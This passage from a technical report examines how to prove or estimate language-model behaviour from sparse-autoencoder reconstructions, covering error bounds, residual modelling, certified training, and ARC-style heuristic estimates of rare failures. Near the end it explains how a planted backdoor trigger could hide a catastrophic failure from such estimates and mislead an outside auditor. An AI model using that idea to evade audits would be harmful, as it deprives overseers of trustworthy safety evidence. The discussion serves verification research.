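The difference is $0.05(s_1 - s_2)$, and these expressions cover exactly the allowed pairs. This matches the contract for a layer, where the reconstruction can be anything that $U$ decodes to and the real activation stays close to that reconstruction.

When the bound is too loose, the tool splits the range of one symbol in half and checks each half separately. Splitting the input range would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut. Each split adds another region to check, so the proof gets longer.

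They tested whether any small change to an input could alter the class the network assigns when the network was confident in that class. An earlier tool had handled up to 15 ReLUs, while theirs handled 500 in a network that recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings, and six layers of 50 in an aircraft collision-avoidance network. For the activity network, with readings scaled between −1 and 1 and changes of up to 0.001 per reading, the proof for all predictions with over 60% confidence took about 1.4 seconds. With changes of up to 0.01, the tool ran out of time or memory at every confidence threshold except 99%.

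The method therefore failed at ten times the perturbation, on a network far smaller than GPT-2, whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each. SAE residuals are usually much larger than 1% of an activation. The tool also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so a proof about a transformer would still need a differential analysis of attention and normalization.

### Modeling the predictable part of the residual

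The residual contains structure that the SAE has missed. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to its residual vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Subtracting the map's prediction would leave between 53% and 92% of the residual's root-mean-square norm. A residual of norm 32 would shrink to about 17 at best, but it must be below 5 in the earlier example with a logit gap of 5.

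A more basic problem is that the map takes the real activation as input, but the checker has only $u$. In the two-entry example at the start of this report, the dictionary's only feature lies along $(1, 0)$. When $a_1$ is positive, the residual is $(0, a_2)$, which a linear map can predict exactly from the activation. But $u$ contains no information about $a_2$, so a proof that starts from $u$ can't use the prediction.

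The checker could use the map's predictions if the residual were a fixed fraction of the activation. For example, if every reconstruction were 0.9 times its activation, dividing it by 0.9 would remove the error. The reconstructions that Engels and colleagues studied are about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted residuals have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so most of what the map predicts is not a multiple of the activation.

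Using the rest requires supplying the missing information along with $u$. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a "low-rank dense side channel", a short list of numbers that are nonzero on nearly every token. A proof can use them as part of $u$, but each interacts with every active feature and with the other dense numbers. With 20 active features and 50 dense numbers, there are 2,415 pairs to check at each token instead of 190. With 768 dense numbers, the channel could hold the entire activation, and the features would be redundant.

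A second SAE trained on the residual would keep the extra information sparse. Engels and colleagues split one SAE's residual into a linearly predictable part and a remainder of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54% and 59% of the variance in their parts unexplained. If the leftover errors are roughly uncorrelated, adding both reconstructions to the original SAE's output would reduce the root-mean-square residual by about 25%.

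A proof could also predict some of the residual using features it already has from earlier parts of the network. However, SAE reconstructions from those parts predicted only 6 to 10% of the residual's variance, and removing 10% of the variance reduces the norm by only about 5%. A proof also has to account for the part of the residual that isn't linearly predictable. When Engels and colleagues added the predictable and unpredictable parts back to the reconstruction separately, each improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

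Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, model the predictable part within the layer itself. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP from its input, using sparse features. Their skip transcoder adds a linear path:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The linear path works well in a proof because it causes no interaction error and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of $W_{\text{skip}}$. The table shows how much the model's loss rises when each approximation, with 32 active features, replaces the MLP's output.

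| Model | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A transcoder could also supply the rule that separate SAEs lack, because it computes a layer's output features from its input. But the transcoder for Pythia-160M has 32,768 features and the MLP it approximates has 3,072 neurons, so encoding an input takes more computation than running the MLP. The figures are also averages, and a proof would still need a bound on the transcoder's residual.

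### Measuring the error again partway through

The checker can run the first few layers on the real input, measure the residual there, and start the recursion from that point instead of propagating the radius from the input. Suppose the measured residual is 0.01 at every layer in the earlier 12-layer example, where $K = 2$ and the transition errors are also 0.01.

| Layers run on the real input | Share of brute-force computation | Final radius |
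|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81.91 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 11 | 92% | 0.03 |

After 12 layers, the checker has computed the exact output, so the proof is brute force. The table's shares of computation don't include bounding the transition errors of the remaining layers, and nobody has yet shown how to bound them as tightly as in the table with little computation. If that were possible, a proof using about half the computation of brute force could certify every correct prediction with a logit gap above 1.27 (for output directions at distance 1). Running the whole network on half of the inputs certifies at most half of them.

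Another remedy is to train the crosscoder to read more points in the network. The checker still derives each radius from the one before, without measuring anything at the added points. Extra points make each step simpler, which can help to locate and bound the transition error, but they can also loosen the bound because the proof multiplies more constants.

### Grouping inputs and reusing proofs

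A checker can also divide the inputs into smaller clusters, with one contract for each. *Interactions between crosscoder features* predicts that tightening its bounds will generally make the proof longer.

How much longer the proof gets depends on how many independent directions the inputs vary in. Halving the width of every cluster means splitting it in two along each direction. With 10 directions this takes about 1,000 times as many clusters, and with 20 about a million times as many. Unless the inputs fall into natural groups, a few rounds of halving will leave most clusters with a single input.

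Clusters could also share parts of their proofs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a method that first proves a property for every activation in a box at some middle layer, called a template. For each new set of inputs, the verifier computes a box at the same layer. If that box lies inside the template, the property follows at once and the verifier skips the remaining layers. With $L$ layers, a template after layer $k$, and a share $\rho$ of the cases falling inside it, the speed-up is

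$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,(L-k)/L},$$

where $c$ is the extra work of building and searching the templates, relative to ordinary verification. For seven layers, a template after the second, $\rho = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, the speed-up is about 1.5. Even if every case matched and templates were free, it would be only 3.5, because the verifier still has to process the first two layers for each case.

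A template also has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of the cases it covers. Suppose 5% of neurons are unstable in each case. If the same 5% are unstable in every case, the template is nearly as precise as a separate proof. If the unstable neurons are independent from case to case, a template for 100 cases has to treat over 99% of neurons as unstable, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the potential for reuse varied widely, though all the cases they compared were perturbations of the same image. Their tool, which drops templates where they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using them. Different sentences are likely to share less than perturbations of one image, so this kind of reuse looks more promising for paraphrases than for a whole dataset.

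### Training for provability

Training is the only remedy that could tighten the bound without making the proof longer. Researchers can retrain either the dictionary or the network.

SAE training can penalize the residual's effect on later layers instead of its size. In the opening example, the next layer computes $y = a_1 - 20a_2$. A single feature along $(1, -20)$ would reproduce $y$ exactly whenever $y$ is positive. For the activation $(3, 0.1)$, the residual would have norm 3.0 and no effect on $y$, but a proof that used only the norm would have to allow $y$ to change by 60. A dictionary trained this way therefore helps only if the proof also bounds the residual in the directions that affect later layers.

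Two methods already described train the dictionary to make proofs easier: Ladner and Althoff's verification training, which targets the residual, and the crosscoder's interaction penalty. Both leave the language model unchanged, so they don't reduce the amplification in its later layers.

Reducing that amplification requires changing the network, and for transformers the results so far are discouraging. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on networks with built-in guarantees, no transformer has a certificate for perturbations as large as those that convolutional image networks can handle. The review describes Lipschitz versions of transformer components as more useful for stable training than for certification. Newhouse and colleagues trained a tightly bounded transformer, but it was much less accurate than an ordinary one. Normalization may be easier to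 deal with, since Heimersheim (2024) removed it from GPT-2 by fine-tuning.

The largest residual for which the proof works is the logit gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, so reducing the constant helps only if this ratio increases. Halving the weights of the last layer, for example, halves both the constant and every logit gap, so the proof certifies exactly the same predictions. The ratio can't exceed the distance to the nearest activation for which the network makes a different prediction. If the SAE's residual is larger than that distance, no amount of smoothing will make the proof work, and only a better dictionary or a more detailed description of the residual can help.

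Certified training targets this ratio directly. One common version, interval bound propagation, draws a box around each training input, propagates the box through the network, and trains the network to give the right answer for the whole box. Das and colleagues describe newer versions, such as SABR, which bounds smaller, carefully chosen parts of the box and improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. To adapt this to an SAE, one would put the boxes around reconstructions and make them large enough to contain the residuals. Checking a box with intervals takes roughly as much compute as running the network twice, far less than a zonotope needs. That is still more compute than brute force if each box covers a single token, so the network would have to tolerate boxes large enough to cover many tokens.

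## Average-case estimates of how errors combine

All the bounds so far allow for errors that combine in the worst way consistent with the information available to the checker. An average-case estimate instead assumes that nothing makes the errors line up. It can be many orders of magnitude smaller than the bounds, but the network's actual error may exceed it.

### Two rules for the same twelve layers

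Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For a fixed residual $e$, each of the $d$ entries of $We$ has variance $\|e\|^2/d$, so $We$ is about as long as $e$. In the worst direction, though, $W$ stretches a vector by a factor of about 2, by a standard result on large random matrices.

Multiplying Lipschitz constants over 12 such layers bounds the growth of the residual by a factor of $2^{12} = 4096$. If the residual's direction is unrelated to the weights, its length hardly changes, so the actual factor is about 1.

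Most of the factor of 4,096 comes from multiplying the constants. If the 12 matrices are independent and very wide, their product stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 5.8. If there were no nonlinearities between the layers, a checker could prove this smaller factor by multiplying out the matrices.

The two rules also combine new errors differently. In the earlier 12-layer example with $K = 2$, errors of 0.01 at the input and at each layer gave a radius of 81.91. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so with random layers the total is about $\sqrt{13} \times 0.01 = 0.036$.

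### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a general theory of such estimates. Their default guess for the average of a product $XY$, when no relation between $X$ and $Y$ is known, is $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. They call this the presumption of independence. The 12-layer example uses it for the residual and the weights, and the rest of the calculation is ordinary deduction.

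They illustrate the idea with twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs up to $N$. This predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. Allowing for known correlations raises the estimate by about 30%. But assuming independence also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

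The argument gave this false conclusion a probability of 100%. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, such as an interval that happens to contain few primes, and not the possibility that someone will notice a correlation that overturns the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments and revises its estimate when someone supplies a new argument. They call this a heuristic estimator. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof, it always returns a best guess. It should respect proofs, for example by never giving a negative estimate for a quantity that someone has proved nonnegative. They listed six properties that an estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six.

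Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the first estimate was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore bias the estimate. A sound bound doesn't have this weakness, so the crosscoder scheme can accept a feature vector $u$ from anybody.

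### Pushing a covariance through a layer

We can estimate what happens to an SAE's residual by replacing the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix describes how much each entry of the residual varies and how the entries vary together. The mean squared length of the residual is $\|m\|^2$ plus the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$.

A linear layer with matrix $W$ transforms both exactly, whatever the distribution:

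$$m \to Wm, \qquad \Sigma \to W\Sigma W^\top.$$

In the opening example, the next layer computes $y = a_1 - 20a_2$. Suppose the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.01. If they are uncorrelated, the error in $y$ has a standard deviation of about 0.28. If $e_1$ is always $20e_2$, the two errors cancel and $y$ is exact. If $e_1$ is always $-20e_2$, the standard deviation is 0.4. When nobody has measured the covariance, the presumption of independence sets it to zero.

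A ReLU needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\mu$ includes the contribution of the reconstruction. Its average output is then

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. A similar formula gives the variance. For $\sigma = 1$:

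| Mean input | Mean output | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| −3 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The error passes through a neuron that is clearly on and disappears at one that is clearly off. At a neuron on the boundary, the error shrinks but also raises the average output by 0.4, even though the input error averages zero.

The covariance between two neurons' outputs is approximately the covariance between their inputs times each neuron's probability of being on. This is the first term of a series that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give in full in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The later terms contain higher powers of the covariance. In a wide random network, they are tiny for two different neurons, but they matter for the variance of a single neuron. In the middle row of the table, for example,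 the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the Gaussian variances exactly.

The checker then adds the covariance of the layer's own transition error and moves on to the next layer. For activations with 768 entries, computing $W\Sigma W^\top$ for a square matrix $W$ takes about as much compute as applying $W$ to 1,536 vectors, so the checker has to reuse one covariance matrix for many tokens.

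Tracking only some of the covariances saves compute but can give absurd results. Christiano and colleagues consider five quantities with variance 1, where neighbors have covariance 0.9 and the other covariances are unknown. Setting the unknown ones to zero gives $y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4 + y_5$ a variance of −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. Assuming instead that the covariance is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step gives a variance of about 1. Christiano and colleagues can fill in the unknown covariances in simple cases like this one but don't know how to do it in general.

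### Estimates for random networks

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since tried to make such estimates match the accuracy of random sampling with the same compute. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of parameters, that makes this possible. The estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from test runs. ARC says it has no formal definition of this requirement.

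Wu and colleagues tested the idea on networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method also tracks higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, they prove that the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width if the required accuracy is high enough. The method performs worse on deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers, sampling outperformed the versions that tracked the most cumulants.

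The method did particularly well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event and give an estimate of zero.

These networks also show that noise need not compound. Their weights have variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, which keeps the variance of the outputs near 1, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Similarly, each matrix doubles the squared length of a small error on average, and the ReLUs then halve it because about half of the neurons are off. By contrast, a bound that multiplies spectral norms would allow the error to grow by a factor of about 260,000 over 12 layers.

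Large errors even shrink as they pass through the network. Two perpendicular inputs of equal length produce activations with a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one wide layer and 0.90 after 12 layers, when the distance between them is about a third of its original value. But the network shrinks the difference between two genuine inputs just as much, so the logit gap that the error must stay below may shrink too.

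Useful error correction removes the error and keeps the signal. For example, suppose a feature's strength should be 0 or 1, and a layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(10x - 4) - \text{ReLU}(10x - 5).$$

This returns exactly 0 when $x \le 0.4$ and exactly 1 when $x \ge 0.5$, so it removes any error smaller than 0.4. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the product of the constants over 12 such layers would be a trillion. A sound proof could handle this case with local slopes if the incoming radius were below 0.4.

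Random networks are a starting point for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC acknowledges that particular high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and that the method would need advice about which ones to track. ARC didn't expect the standard method to work even for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters for which matching the performance of sampling would be "a major research breakthrough".

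Depth remains a problem without training. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry in ARC's estimation contest, combines covariance propagation with ordinary sampling at a ratio of three to one. It reports a 25% improvement over its baseline on networks of width 1,024 and depth 16.

### Is the unexplained part random?

We can test this estimate on the max-of-four network because we know its attention error exactly. Under the presumption of independence, we estimate the squared Frobenius norm of a product of two matrices by multiplying their squared norms and dividing by the number of entries summed over, which is 32 here. For the product of the four leftover matrices, this gives a typical entry of about 0.2 and a largest difference within a row of roughly 1 to 1.5. The true largest difference is 1.85, and the sound bound that handled one matrix at a time was 97. The estimate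 is far closer than the bound, but it's too low, so a guarantee based on it would have been false.

Gross and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the leftover with random noise. The error bound for the real network was about four standard deviations worse than the bound for the noise. They suspect this is because training on uniformly random sequences gives large maximums much more weight than small ones.

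Their results for other toy models are less encouraging. For modular addition, they report "very preliminary" evidence that randomizing the unexplained part makes the bound worsen almost as steeply as assuming the worst case does. If this holds up, the main problem there is that the unexplained part contains something the network's performance depends on, rather than the worst-case reasoning. An average-case estimate that treated that part as noise would also predict poor performance. They think that few interpretations leave out only noise and still can't be proved. If so, average-case estimates would help in few cases.

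SAE residuals aren't random either, since Engels and colleagues could predict much of their variation from the activations. *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) found that these residuals change GPT-2's predictions much more than random vectors of the same norm. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the effect doesn't look unusually large compared with that of random perturbations that better match how real activations vary.

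A modest amount of structure in the residual can change an estimate drastically. In the earlier example, with a residual of norm 32 in a random direction and a logit gap of 5, the rival token overtakes the prediction in about one in 130,000 cases. If the residual's standard deviation is twice as large along the one direction that determines the gap, this happens in about one in 65 cases, although the residual's norm is almost the same. A covariance matrix measured on real residuals would reveal the difference, but the probabilities would still depend on the Gaussian assumption.

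### Use in a safety claim

Christiano and colleagues see heuristic arguments as a third option alongside interpretability and formal proof. A machine could check a heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the conclusion would remain open to revision. They doubt that even very simple properties of very small models can be formally proved, because a proof has to rule out every correlation that might matter. They point out that proving a similar estimate for a large system of colliding billiard balls would in effect require proving that life is unlikely to evolve in it.

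ARC's main proposed application is estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. ARC calculates that if the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$. Guarantees based on sampling cannot establish a probability this low, and worst-case bounds for large models are vacuous.

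A planted trigger could make all three conditions hold together without changing their separate probabilities. The catastrophe's probability could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks will require access to the training history or the selection process. ARC argues that the estimator need not be able to verify the explanation it receives, because the aim is accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Accuracy on average may satisfy a developer who produces the explanation during training, but it gives an outside auditor little reason to trust a network whose developer might have tampered with it.

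An average-case estimate can't replace a proof that no input causes a failure. For an ordinary accuracy rate, it is also weaker evidence than sampling, whose confidence level doesn't depend on how the network works. It is most useful for failures too rare to sample, as long as its independence assumptions are stated so that others can test them.

Estimates can also help researchers who still want a proof. If a residual affects the output much more than estimated, their account of the network is missing some correlation. They can use the proof's limited compute on the neurons and feature pairs where the discrepancy is largest.
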